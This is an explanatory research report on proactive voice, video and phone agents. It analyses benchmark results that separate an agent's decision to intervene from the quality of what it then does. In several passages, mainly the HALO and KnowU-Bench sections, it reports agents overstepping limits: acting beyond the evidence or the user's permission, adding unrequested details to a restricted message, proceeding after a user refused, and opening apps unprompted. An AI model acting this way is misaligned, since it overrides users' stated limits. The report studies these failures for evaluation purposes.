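# The gap between deciding to act and acting correctly in tool-using multimodal agents

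## Agents that decide for themselves when to act

A multimodal agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes in sound, images or video as well as text, and acts by speaking or sending commands to other software. Most of these agents wait for a request. A proactive agent may act without one. It listens or watches continuously and stays silent unless it finds a reason to step in. It can pick the right moment and still do the wrong thing, such as stating a false fact or sending a command with the wrong date. The decision-execution gap is how far the agent's help falls short in the cases where it was right to help.

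Such agents are already available outside research labs. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* covers a family of models, including Gemini 3.8 Live, that accept streaming audio, text and up to one video frame per second, reply in speech, and can use outside software during the conversation. One setting, "proactive audio", lets the model leave a remark unanswered when it is not relevant. Despite its name, the setting adds restraint, and an agent that listens all day needs a lot of it. Oberoi (2026), in *Plaud's new earbuds take notes, then take action*, described $249.99 earbuds whose selling point is software that remembers conversations and acts on them through Gmail, Google Calendar, Notion and Slack. Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, used the term "overhearing agent" for an agent that listens to people talking with one another and helps in the background, for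 example by scheduling a meeting while colleagues compare calendars. It cannot ask them what they meant, so it has to infer their intentions from what it hears.

### What a tool call looks like

A language model on its own can only produce output for someone to read or hear. To look something up in a calendar, or change it, the model needs a tool: a function in another program, which developers describe to the model by its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. A tool call is a structured request to use that function. It holds the tool's name and its arguments, meaning the particular values for this occasion. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives the example of a user who wants to know the weather in Paris: the model returns a call to a tool named get_weather, with Paris as the location. A call that searches a calendar for a free hour on the afternoon of Friday 11 December might look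 like this:

```
{
  "name": "find_free_time",
  "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-11", "after": "12:00", "minutes": 60}
}
```

The developer's application sends the model the conversation and the list of tools. The model returns a call, the application runs the matching code and sends back the result, and the model then writes its answer or makes another call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The code that carries out the call usually has no information about what the user wanted. OpenAI offers a strict setting that forces every call to fit the declared format. This prevents a missing date but not a wrong one, because any date fits the format.

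### Acting without an instruction

*ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reactive and proactive agents using the example of a home air conditioner. In the reactive version, the user tells the agent to turn it on, set it to 23 °C and put the fan on level 2. In the proactive version, the agent combines several pieces of information without being asked: the phone's navigation shows that the user is nearly home, the temperature outside is above 35 °C, the user has complained about the heat on social media, and the user's profile lists a preference for 23 °C and fan level 2 on hot days. The agent then offers to turn on the air conditioner and applies those settings once the user agrees.

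The reactive user's instruction already contains the action and both settings, so the agent mostly has to copy them into a tool call. The proactive agent gets only a "yes" and must find the two settings, 23 and 2, itself.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an agent proactive. The agent must introduce something the user's instruction did not already settle, such as when to act or what goal to pursue. Silence must have been a real option. The agent must also have chosen based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences, with the user's benefit as part of its objective. A kitchen timer speaks first but is not proactive, because the user set the time in advance. In the paper's account, an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Staying silent has value of its own because it keeps the other three options open for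 later.

A trigger is the event or remark that makes an intervention appropriate. *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (Yadav, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that the user has named ("watch for someone knocking on my door"), cues that the user gives unintentionally (such as a hesitation), and situations whose meaning calls for help (such as a boarding announcement when the user is waiting at an airport gate). Listening for a knock is similar to running a kitchen timer, except that the agent has to recognise the knock among the other sounds of a house, while a timer only has to count.

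### A dentist appointment at three

Suppose it is Monday 7 December 2026, and a woman is arranging a meeting with a colleague while an assistant listens through her earphones. "Friday at three works for me," she says. Her calendar shows a dentist appointment on Friday at three. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, made this sort of situation one of the four tasks in ProVoice-Bench, their test of proactive voice agents: the agent should interrupt when the user's words contradict the records on the user's phone. To help her, the assistant must do the following, in order:

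1. hear the words correctly, and know that she was the one who said them;
2. notice that the time she has just agreed to is the time of the dentist appointment;
3. decide to speak now, and not stay silent;
4. choose a tool, here the one that searches the calendar for free time;
5. fill in the arguments, which means turning "Friday" into 11 December and picking a sensible range of hours;
6. word the reply: "You have the dentist at three on Friday. You're free from half past four."

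The trigger decision is the choice to intervene or stay silent at a given moment, and here it ends when the assistant decides to speak. Execution is everything after that: the choice of tool, its arguments, and the words she hears. This order is logical and not necessarily chronological, since a single model may produce the whole response at once.

Some developers build systems that separate the decision to act from the action. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-ear assistant with two models. A small model follows the conversation and flags when the wearer needs help, and a larger one then writes the one to three words that the wearer hears. The developers trained the larger model to produce nothing when the small one raises a false alarm, so it can overrule the decision to act. In a study with 15 participants, who answered interview questions about a passage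 they had just read, the assistant raised accuracy from 37% to 87%.

Yadav and colleagues instead use one model and add two tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) to its vocabulary, one for interrupting and one for silence. During training, when a case calls for an alert, the target output is the interrupting token followed by the words of the alert. When a case calls for silence, the target is only the silent token. This clearly separates the trigger decision, which is the first token, from execution, which is the text that follows.

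### Thinking before acting

Chain-of-thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. In the calendar case, the model might write, "She has agreed to Friday at three, but the dentist is at three that day. She has probably forgotten, so I should tell her and look for another time." A thinking mode is a setting, or a separate version of a model, that produces such text before answering. Google offers both: Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has an adjustable thinking level, set to minimum by default to keep delays short, and a version named Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking does more of its reasoning in the background. Delay matters because a warning about the dentist is of little use once the call is over. Zhu and Callison-Burch propose that an overhearing agent use written language only for thinking, because people in the middle of a conversation have no time to read it. Only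 the agent's tool calls would then reach anyone. The reasoning text comes before both the trigger decision and the tool call, so a thinking mode that raises an agent's overall score may have improved its timing, its execution or both.

### Reference answers for speech and for silence

A benchmark for proactive agents, meaning a fixed set of test cases with reference answers, has to include cases where the right answer is to say nothing. Without them, an agent that interrupted constantly would look perfect because it would never miss a trigger. But triggers are rare in a realistic stream, so an agent that never spoke would be right nearly all the time. Tang and colleagues warn against relying on plain accuracy for this reason.

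ProVoice-Bench has 1,182 cases, some with a trigger and some without. Each includes a recorded conversation, the state of the user's phone, a description of the cue, and a reference tool call and reply. In ProactiveMobile, the reference answer is a sequence of function calls, which is empty when nothing needs doing. Kong and colleagues also accept between one and three different answers per case, because reasonable people want different help. The woman with the dentist appointment might be equally happy with a bare reminder or one with another time attached.

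Tests that run as a live stream can set periods when the agent should stay silent. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark of real-time assistants in everyday scenes, marks such periods and counts any substantive output during them as a failure, even if the content is plausible. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), which covers agents in physical surroundings, includes sessions that call for no speech. It counts any speech in those sessions as a false intervention and grades the worst thing the system said.

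It is easy to check whether an agent stayed silent, but harder to check a spoken reply, because there are many correct ways to tell someone about a dentist appointment. Many researchers use a second language model to compare the reply with a reference answer, a method known as model-as-judge. The judge typically receives the situation, the agent's output, the reference answer and scoring instructions, and returns a score. ProVoice-Bench uses scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

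Chen and colleagues checked their judge against people. Claude had written their practice conversations, so they chose a judge from a different company, GPT-4o, and had it rate whispers on a five-point scale, from irrelevant to used at once by the wearer. Then 21 people rated the whispers in 120 of the same dialogues. The correlation between the judge's ratings and those of a randomly chosen person was 0.652, and the correlation between pairs of people was 0.636, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relation. The judge therefore agreed with a person about as well as people agreed with each other, but two people often rated the same whisper differently. An average over hundreds of cases can absorb this much disagreement, but a verdict on a single reply deserves more caution.

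### Why the right decision does not ensure the right response

In the earphones example, the assistant may speak up at the right moment, about the right remark, and then book the meeting for Friday at three, when the user has a dentist appointment. Or it may search for free time on the wrong Friday, tell her that the dentist is at four, or call a tool that does not exist. In each case it was right to act, so it would get full marks if scored on timing alone. Xu and colleagues saw this in the models they tested and described it as a gap between "knowing when to speak" and "knowing what to do". They pointed to two symptoms, semantic drift (output that gradually departs from what the user meant) and hallucinated tool calls (calls with no basis in the tools, the context or the request).

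Part of the gap arises because a trigger decision has only two possible values, so an agent can get it right by luck or for a bad reason. An assistant that misheard "Thursday at three", found some other clash on Thursday and interrupted would still get credit for interrupting. The response, however, has to be right in several respects at once. If the tool, the date, the hours and the wording each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and real errors tend to cluster, but having to get several things right at once still makes success less likely.

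One argument against separating timing from content is that whether to speak depends on what the agent has to offer. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the two as parts of one action. If the only help available is poor or risky, silence can be the better choice even when the need is real. By that reasoning, an assistant about to give the woman a wrong time should have kept quiet, so its error was partly one of timing. Tang and colleagues still recommend evaluating the response twice: once with the benchmark supplying the right moment, which isolates the quality of the help, and once with the agent choosing its own moment, which includes the effects of bad timing. It remains unclear what goes wrong between decision and response when the timing is not in doubt.

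That question concerns only one of the ways an assistant can fail its user. The woman's assistant fails to notice if it mishears the time or doesn't connect her remark with the calendar. It decides wrongly if it has both facts and stays silent, or if it interrupts her about a Friday when she has nothing scheduled. It executes wrongly if it is right to speak up but gets the tool, the arguments or the wording wrong.

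Researchers have drawn similar distinctions for other agents. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, separates false passivity and unwarranted intervention from failures in operating the screen. In one photo clean-up task, the agent started at the right time and within the user's rules but failed to complete the job. *OSReward* (2026), on agents that operate computers, divides execution failures more finely, distinguishing an agent that reads the screen correctly but plans badly from one that plans well but clicks in the wrong place. *EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) tests assistants that see through a wearer's camera and asks each model to state the problem it saw, its evidence and the help it proposes, so that a reviewer can tell a misread scene from bad advice.

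Without them, a failure to notice and a failure to decide are hard to tell apart, because both can end in silence. *Omni-Life* recorded 1,720 sessions in which an assistant should have intervened but produced nothing, and its failure categories don't identify the internal cause. An execution failure, by contrast, leaves a tool call or a sentence that someone can compare with the correct one.

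## How deciding and acting are scored separately

ProVoice-Bench, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2026, scores the trigger decision on its own and then together with the response. Half of its 1,182 cases contain a trigger, and in the rest the agent should stay silent.

The cases fall into four tasks. In the first, as with the dentist appointment, the user says something that the phone's records contradict. In the second, the agent has to infer an unstated intention from the user's speech and those records. In the third, it follows a conversation until a moment that calls for help, and in the fourth, it listens for sounds in the surroundings. The published rates are consistent with task sizes of 360, 422, 250 and 150 cases, in that order.

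The audio is synthetic. Xu and colleagues left about three-quarters of a second between most turns, let some speakers overlap, added echo to imitate a distant voice, and mixed in background noise. When they withheld the state of the user's phone, the models caught far fewer contradictions. Because the researchers chose the conversations and the even split, the results don't measure how often triggers occur in ordinary life.

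### From recall to response accuracy

Three of the benchmark's measures concern only the trigger decision. Recall is the share of triggers on which the agent stepped in. The false positive rate is the share of cases calling for silence in which it stepped in. Accuracy is the share of all cases in which it correctly spoke or stayed silent.

The fourth measure, response accuracy, brings in execution. The judge model, Qwen3-80B, scores the tool call and the reply separately, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The case score is then:

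case score = (tool score + reply score) ÷ 2, if the trigger decision was right

case score = 0, if the trigger decision was wrong

Response accuracy is the average case score over all 1,182 cases. Suppose the assistant warns the woman about the dentist in the right words but searches for free time on the wrong Friday. If the judge gives the reply 1 and the tool call 0.5, the case scores 0.75. If the assistant says nothing, the case scores 0. A case where nothing clashes also scores 0 if the assistant interrupts her, however well it words the interruption.

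Xu and colleagues tested four open models, with between 7 and 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also ran three of them in a thinking mode. These are the results without thinking:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Response accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (30 billion) | 0.687 | 0.382 | 0.652 | 0.573 |
| Step-Audio-R1 (33 billion) | 0.941 | 0.866 | 0.538 | 0.393 |
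| Qwen2.5-Omni (7 billion) | 0.618 | 0.377 | 0.620 | 0.484 |
| Mimo-Audio (7 billion) | 0.491 | 0.255 | 0.618 | 0.496 |

### Over-triggering

Step-Audio-R1 missed only about 35 of the 591 triggers, but it also interrupted in about 512 of the 591 cases where it should have stayed silent. Intervening when no trigger is present is called over-triggering, and it is measured by the false positive rate. *MemoProAgent* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean speaking more than once about the same thing, even if the reminder was correct the first time.

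Yadav and colleagues found the same fault in an audio model with no training in when to stay silent. Given a sound to listen for in noisy kitchen recordings, the model caught 98.3% of the sounds as they began but stayed silent in only 3.9% of the cases where the sound was absent. Even a combined score can hide the problem. The F1 score, which balances recall against the share of alerts that were right, was 66.9 for this model and 67.5 for the version the researchers trained to interrupt selectively. In *Omni-Life*, the assistant with the highest recall, 20%, got no session fully right.

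Step-Audio-R1's extreme rate needs a qualification, because it was measured with thinking off and the model's developers trained it to reason before replying. According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), by StepFun's audio team, a fifth of the available reward on audio questions in the last stage of training depended on whether the model wrote any reasoning. Without that reward, its reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500. With thinking on, it interrupted in only 29% of the silent cases. This qualification doesn't apply to the other three models, which interrupted in 26% to 38% of those cases.

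Those rates would be worse in everyday use than they look. Half the benchmark's cases contain a trigger. If only one moment in a hundred did, an agent with Qwen3-Omni's rates would step in correctly about 7 times and wrongly about 378 times over 1,000 moments. A real agent might do better, because the benchmark's silent cases may be harder than an average minute of someone's day, but it would have to do much better before people would keep it switched on.

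Newer models also tend to act when they shouldn't in text-only tests. In *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026), agents had to keep a user's timetable up to date from chat messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable in 96.5% of the steps that needed no change, and missed 21.9% of the steps that did need one. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on tasks that used emails, calendars and other personal records. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and rejected 3,575. In 61% of the rejected responses, the agent had acted too early or gone further than the evidence or the user's permission allowed.

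Commercial voice systems can fail in the opposite way, by speaking too rarely. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested an earlier Gemini Live model and two of OpenAI's realtime models on people doing physical tasks. All three models respond mainly when the user speaks, and people seldom speak while working with their hands. On average, each model spoke less than once per session.

### A score for execution alone

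Xu and colleagues claim that models are better at deciding when to speak than at deciding what to do. An obvious way to check this is to subtract response accuracy from recall. The difference is 0.548 for Step-Audio-R1, which looks like a large failure of execution, and −0.005 for Mimo-Audio, which looks like none.

Recall covers only the cases with a trigger, while response accuracy also covers the cases where the model should stay silent. Step-Audio-R1's 512 false alarms therefore don't affect its recall, but each one counts as a zero in its response accuracy. Mimo-Audio stayed silent more often and got credit for correct silences, which hides how well it did when it spoke.

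A fairer measure is the conditional execution score (q), which is the average case score over the cases where the agent rightly intervened. Xu and colleagues do not report q, so the derivation and resulting scores are this report's own, based on their figures.

Half the cases contain a trigger. The agent intervenes in a share of them equal to its recall, and those cases score q on average, while the missed ones score 0. In the other half, the agent rightly stays silent in a share equal to 1 minus its false positive rate. If each correct silence scores 1 and each false alarm scores 0, then:

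response accuracy = 0.5 × recall × q + 0.5 × (1 − false positive rate)

For Qwen3-Omni this becomes:

0.573 = 0.5 × 0.687 × q + 0.5 × 0.618

The second term is 0.309, which leaves 0.264 for the cases with a trigger. Dividing 0.264 by 0.3435 gives a q of about 0.77, so the decision-execution gap, 1 − q, is about 0.23.

| Model | Recall minus response accuracy | Conditional execution score (q) | Decision-execution gap (1 − q) |
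|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.114 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 0.548 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.134 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Mimo-Audio | −0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four models have a gap between deciding and acting, but subtracting one score from the other is a poor way to measure its size. Mimo-Audio has the largest gap, though it appeared to have none when measured this way. Step-Audio-R1 does better than both of the smaller models once it has rightly decided to speak, even though subtraction made its gap appear by far the largest.

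The same figures show how much credit models lost to each kind of error. Accuracy is the score a model would have received with perfect execution, so 1 minus accuracy is the credit lost to bad decisions, and accuracy minus response accuracy is the credit lost to bad execution. Wrong trigger decisions account for 74% to 81% of the lost credit, depending on the model, so on this benchmark they are a bigger problem than the gap between deciding to act and acting correctly.

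The calculation assumes that correct silences score 1. Xu and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but their results imply a value close to 1. If correct silences scored 0, no model's response accuracy could exceed half its recall, and Qwen3-Omni could not have scored above 0.34. The tightest limit comes from Qwen3-Omni in thinking mode, which could have reached its score on the contradiction task only if its correct silences averaged at least 0.97. Using 0.97 instead of 1 would raise the four values of q by at most 0.05 and leave their order unchanged.

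### Right decisions made by luck

The conditional execution score includes every right decision, even those the agent reached by chance. This matters a great deal in the contradiction task. Step-Audio-R1 interrupted in 88% of cases where the user's words contradicted the phone and 96% of cases where they did not. The figures were 32% and 43% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 38% and 39% for Mimo-Audio. These three models interrupted at least as often when nothing was wrong, so an interruption was not evidence of a contradiction. Only Qwen3-Omni interrupted slightly more often when there was a contradiction, at 43% against 36%.

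The values of q for this task are correspondingly poor: 0.64 for Qwen3-Omni, 0.48 for Step-Audio-R1, 0.37 for Mimo-Audio and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-Omni. An agent that interrupts without noticing the contradiction is unlikely to mention it, so the score counts a failure to notice as bad execution.

Inferring an unstated intention is a fairer test of Xu and colleagues' claim, because three of the models could tell triggers from silent cases. Qwen3-Omni stepped in on 75% of the triggers and 20% of the silent cases, Mimo-Audio on 85% and 29%, and Qwen2.5-Omni on 71% and 24%. Most of their right decisions therefore had some basis in what they heard or read. Their q values were still only 0.77, 0.55 and 0.61, respectively. Luck can't explain all of that shortfall, so these models sometimes recognised that the user needed something but provided the wrong thing.

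### What a score of 0.77 can mean

Qwen3-Omni's 0.77 is the average score of its interventions, not the share that were right. Under the three-level judge, a case can score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so many mixtures of scores produce the same average. An agent could average 0.77 with 77% of its interventions perfect and the rest worthless, or with about 7% perfect and all the others at 0.75. A user would much prefer the second agent if those others lost the quarter point for an awkward phrase, but the first if they lost it for putting a meeting on the wrong day.

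Partial credit also hides which half of the response failed. An agent would get Mimo-Audio's score of 0.50 if it always said the right thing but never made a useful tool call, or if it always made the right call but never said anything useful.

The judge may also have favoured some of the models. Qwen3-80B belongs to the same family as two of the four, and Step-Audio-R1 produces its text with a component based on Qwen2.5. Only Mimo-Audio, which came last, has no reported Qwen ancestry in these sources. Model judges often favour their own answers or those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, other judges rarely placed Qwen's answers first, but Qwen ranked its own higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer made little difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found family preference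 even when judges followed a detailed scoring guide.

Judges don't always favor models from their own family, though. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was harsher on a smaller Qwen model than the other judges were, by 2.78 percentage points. A bias of a few points could narrow the gap between Qwen3-Omni (0.77) and Step-Audio-R1 (0.69), but it would not make Mimo-Audio's 0.50 a good score. A second judge from another developer, or a sample of human ratings, would show whether bias affected these scores.

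### Giving every model the same moments

Each model's q covers only the triggers it caught, about 556 for Step-Audio-R1 and about 406 for Qwen3-Omni. The triggers that a cautious model misses are probably harder than those it catches, so the whole difference in q between the two models could come from Step-Audio-R1 attempting harder cases. For example, if Step-Audio-R1 caught everything Qwen3-Omni caught and matched its average of 0.77 on those cases, an average of 0.49 on its other 150 or so cases would lower its overall q to 0.69.

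Multiplying recall by q gives the average help delivered per trigger, counting a missed trigger as no help. Step-Audio-R1 scores 0.65 on this measure and Qwen3-Omni scores 0.53. On average, Step-Audio-R1 therefore gave more help when users needed it, although it also interrupted almost constantly.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing when the models speak. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this using first-person video of a remote instructor talking someone through a kitchen task. It first let each model choose when to speak, then made the model speak once at every moment when the person had needed help and suppressed everything else it said. It also gave the model the true history of the session at each point, so that one bad remark could not affect the next.

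When the models were given the moments to speak, the share of remarks that gave the needed guidance in time rose from 15% to 29% for Gemini 3.8 Live and from 8% to 35% for JoyAI-VL-Interaction, a streaming model from the Chinese retailer JD. About two-thirds of their remarks still fell short. Telling the models what had just happened, such as which action the person had got wrong, raised the shares to only 35% and 40%. Some of the remaining failures may be remarks that came too late, since the models still took time to answer. Others may have been sensible advice that differed from the instructor's, because a judge model credited only guidance equivalent to the instructor's.

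This shortfall is much larger than the one in ProVoice-Bench, and differences between the tests would explain that. ProVoice-Bench gives partial credit and provides the phone's records to the model. Zhao and colleagues gave no credit for nearly correct content, and their models had to work out from video what the person was doing.

*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026), another test of live audio and video models, scores response quality only where the model responded, so its measure is close to q. One of its tasks has 164 videos of people making a mistake in a procedure. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime both spoke during the mistake in every video, so their responses were scored on the same cases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, accepted 65% of GPT-Realtime-2.1's responses and 51% of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime's. The published results do not include a false positive rate for this task,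 so the models' perfect timing may partly reflect a tendency to speak whether or not there is a mistake.

Qwen3-Omni was also tested on that benchmark, where its responses averaged 17 out of 100 across six tasks, compared with 0.77 in ProVoice-Bench. The six tasks include counting repeated movements and changing an answer after an interruption, and the judge marks each response as either right or wrong. A conditional execution score therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so only scores from the same test are worth comparing.

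### Stronger models and human judges

Xu and colleagues' tables include no leading commercial model, so the gap might only reflect weak models. The best available check on this is *HALO*, which covers recent commercial systems and relies on human verdicts. It is text-only, so it doesn't measure how well a model hears or sees.

Pei and colleagues report that their annotators rejected 991 well-timed interventions. Their other published figures imply that about 3,800 were accepted, which is about 79% of the well-timed interventions by our calculation. The share ranges from 50% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to 90% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92% for Grok 4.7. On this evidence, the gap is smaller for stronger models but remains in all of them.

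The annotators also recorded why they rejected a response. Of 623 well-timed reminders they rejected, 53% gave too little help. One model told a user to free a jammed panel but left out the stored instruction not to pry at it, which another model had passed on. Of 312 rejected actions with outside effects, such as sending a message, 76% went too far. According to one user's records, a message could contain only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 had read that restriction but still added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

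ProVoice-Bench has no comparable record of causes. Xu and colleagues blamed semantic drift and hallucinated tool calls but counted neither. A program could have found invented tool names by comparing each call with the list of available tools, although invented arguments would take more work to find. Drift would be harder to count because each case calls for a single output. The agent's reply can misread the earlier conversation, but the agent has no earlier turns of its own to drift from.

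## Right moment, wrong help in live audio and video assistants

An assistant that watches a live stream, unlike the models in ProVoice-Bench, can speak at any second and has to keep checking whether something has changed. *Omni-Life* tests this harder problem with 400 videos, 277 synthetic and 123 real. In 290 of them, someone needs help at least once, for a total of 555 required interventions. In the other 110, the assistant should stay silent throughout.

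Every session starts with a standing request, such as to watch a baby and warn of a fall. The assistant therefore doesn't have to infer what the user cares about, as an overhearing agent would. Each required intervention has a reference answer and a time window, often three to five seconds long. The assistant gets credit only if it starts to reply inside the window and a judge model accepts the content. The judge compares the reply with the reference answer without seeing the video, and gives no partial credit.

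The test covered twelve configurations of real-time models. The best, an open model named MOSS-VL, handled 13 of the 290 assistance videos (4.48%) fully correctly, meaning it made every required intervention and no others. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 3.79%. Four people averaged 53.10% on the same test, so it is hard for humans too. Every model failed all 97 videos that needed more than one intervention.

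### Talkative models and silent ones

The researchers also separated timing from content at each of the 555 moments. The table gives the results for six of the models as percentages. The last column is the share of the 110 silent videos in which the model stayed quiet throughout.

| Model | On time, correct | On time, wrong | Late | No later reply | Silent videos kept silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
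| JoyAI | 20.0 | 74.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| AURA | 12.6 | 83.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 4.1 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 67.6 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 83.8 | 93.6 |
| Gander | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 99.1 |

The first four columns don't quite add up to 100 because they leave out failed sessions and replies that the researchers had already matched to another moment.

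AURA and JoyAI, both open models, nearly always began a reply inside the window, but the reply was usually wrong. Gemini 3.8 Live gave no reply between the moment the need arose and the end of the video in 83.8% of cases. If every on-time reply had been correct, JoyAI's success rate would have risen from 20% to about 95%, but Gemini's only from 3.4% to 7.4%.

Xu and colleagues' description, that models are better at knowing when to speak than at knowing what to do, therefore seems to fit JoyAI and AURA but not Gemini. Even for the first two it is generous, because they hardly ever stopped talking. The benchmark's F1 score makes it possible to work out how much they said:

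F1 = 2 × correct interventions ÷ (all responses + 555)

JoyAI made 111 correct interventions and had an F1 of 0.0167, which implies about 12,700 responses, or 32 per video. The same calculation gives about 8,000 responses for AURA and 142 for Gemini. With 32 responses in a video, one is likely to fall inside almost any time window, so JoyAI's good timing is weak evidence that it detected anything.

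The quieter models also have a gap between deciding to speak and replying correctly. Gemini spoke on time about 41 times, and 19 of those replies were correct. MOSS-VL spoke on time about 88 times, and 32 were correct. These shares are like the conditional execution score but without partial credit, and they come from few cases. Both models lost far more by staying silent than by saying the wrong thing.

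### What the wrong replies contained

*Omni-Life* counts a reply as wrong if it is false, leaves out something essential, or is of no use, so AURA's 83.4% is not a hallucination rate. Much of AURA's output wasn't language, and the logs for 96% of its sessions contain unusable output such as bare timestamps. When water began to leak from a kitchen ceiling, AURA produced only a timestamp inside the window, and its first real sentence came 57 seconds into the video. The researchers could not establish whether a user would have heard the timestamps.

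Other wrong replies are easier to interpret. They came on time, but the models had misread the scene, so the error began before any decision about what to do. In one real video, a baby was choking and the mother was giving first aid, while AURA reported that the child was still eating and smiling. In a synthetic video, an assistant encouraged a person with a white cane to keep walking towards an open manhole. JoyAI counted twelve cups of coffee on a tray that held three.

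Two further cases are closer to pure failures of execution. MiniCPM-o 4.5, another open model, recognised that a man had fallen on a wet bathroom floor. It advised cleaning up the water immediately and helping him up, while the reference answer was to avoid moving him hastily and to call for emergency help. In the other case, a restaurant robot was supposed to greet guests and invite them to sit down. When two guests came in, MOSS-VL responded on time, but instead of greeting them, it stated that they had been greeted.

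In a separate test, the models could often identify the right content. The researchers asked two multiple-choice questions about each video, one on what the assistant should say and one on when. Gemini answered 78.25% of the content questions correctly, close to the human average of 82.13%, and 51.25% of the timing questions. AURA and JoyAI also did much better on this test than in the live one, with 66% and 63% on content.

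Picking an answer from a list is easier than composing one, so these scores overstate what the models could have said unaided. A question also prompts the model to respond, and a live stream usually has no such prompt. In the live test, Gemini did better when prompted. It correctly answered 6 of the 15 questions that people in the videos asked aloud, but gave only 2 of the 149 required warnings.

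### Coverage against silence

To test whether prompting helps models that know the answer but don't speak, the researchers sent five of the models regular reminders during the videos. Repeating the full request every five seconds raised Gemini's share of correct, timely interventions from 3.4% to 20.5%, but it also raised its unwanted remarks from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute when it should have stayed silent. Interruptions that frequent would make an assistant too annoying to use in a kitchen, and even more so in a meeting.

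Gemini probably hadn't forgotten its task, because repeating the whole request every second helped it hardly more than an equally frequent general reminder to carry on and stay silent unless needed (12.4% versus 11.7%). Most of the gain seems to have come from receiving a message at all. Venus-Omni, an open model, benefited more from the details. It rose from 2.0% to 6.7% with the general reminder and to 13.5% with the full one, but with the full one it also made almost 22 unwanted remarks per minute. Qwen3.5 Flash gained nothing from any of the reminders.

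Coverage can improve while the overall service gets worse. When the researchers gave MOSS-VL its request as speech instead of text, its correct interventions rose from 5.8% to 13.5% of those required. However, it stayed quiet through only 16% of the silent videos, down from 83%, and its share of fully correct assistance videos fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. The speech reached MOSS-VL as a series of transcribed messages, each opening a new turn for it to reply, so the change may have worked much as the reminders did.

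### Locating the failure

The phone agents in *KnowU-Bench* face the same choice between acting and holding back, but without live audio or video. The agent gets a written log of the user's habits, the time and place, and the phone's screen, then must act, ask permission or do nothing. The largest Qwen3.5 model correctly held back in 73.7% of the situations that called for no action, but acted in only 31.8% of those that called for action, compared with 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

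The researchers sorted all of Claude's failures on the 64 proactive tasks by cause. Its success rates imply 20 failures. In 12 it intervened without a good reason, in 4 it did nothing when it should have helped, and in 1 it went ahead after the user had refused. Only 3 were failures to operate the phone.

In the photo clean-up task, the agent started correctly but got stuck among image previews and pop-ups, and never deleted the old screenshots. Better control of the screen would have fixed that. In another task, an agent opened a shopping app and navigated to the account page without difficulty, although nothing suggested that the user wanted to buy anything. Better screen control would not have helped there, because the agent should never have opened the app.

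Twenty failures by one model are too few to estimate precisely what share each type of failure makes up. Still, they are consistent with the results from ProVoice-Bench, where wrong trigger decisions also hurt performance more than bad execution did.

Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, took the opposite approach and removed the decision about timing. Their text-only benchmark, PROBE, has 1,000 cases, each with one hidden problem to solve, so staying silent is never correct. In each case, the model gets about 80 workplace documents that contain evidence of the problem, such as an overdue review that is holding up a colleague. The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem, and choose one of about 25 actions with the right details filled in.

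The best models at the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.40 out of 1 on the last stage. They are more than a year old, so their scores matter less now than the pattern of errors. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, both scored 0.42 on identifying the problem, but on acting they scored 0.38 and 0.20. GPT-4.1-mini had found far fewer of the relevant documents, so it may have identified the problem but lacked the names and dates needed to fix it.

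When the models identified the problem but failed to solve it, they had chosen the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. More often they chose the right action but got its details wrong. In those cases, depending on the model, 65% to 80% of the failed actions lacked a critical detail and 35% to 46% contained an incorrect one, with some having both faults. In the calendar example, the assistant would have called the right tool but left out the date.

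*ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes its stages from video of people at work. A model first decides whether help is needed and which of 75 tasks is under way. It has to name the current step only if it decides to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 scores, out of 100, were 80 for the decision to help, 52 for the task and 21 for the step.

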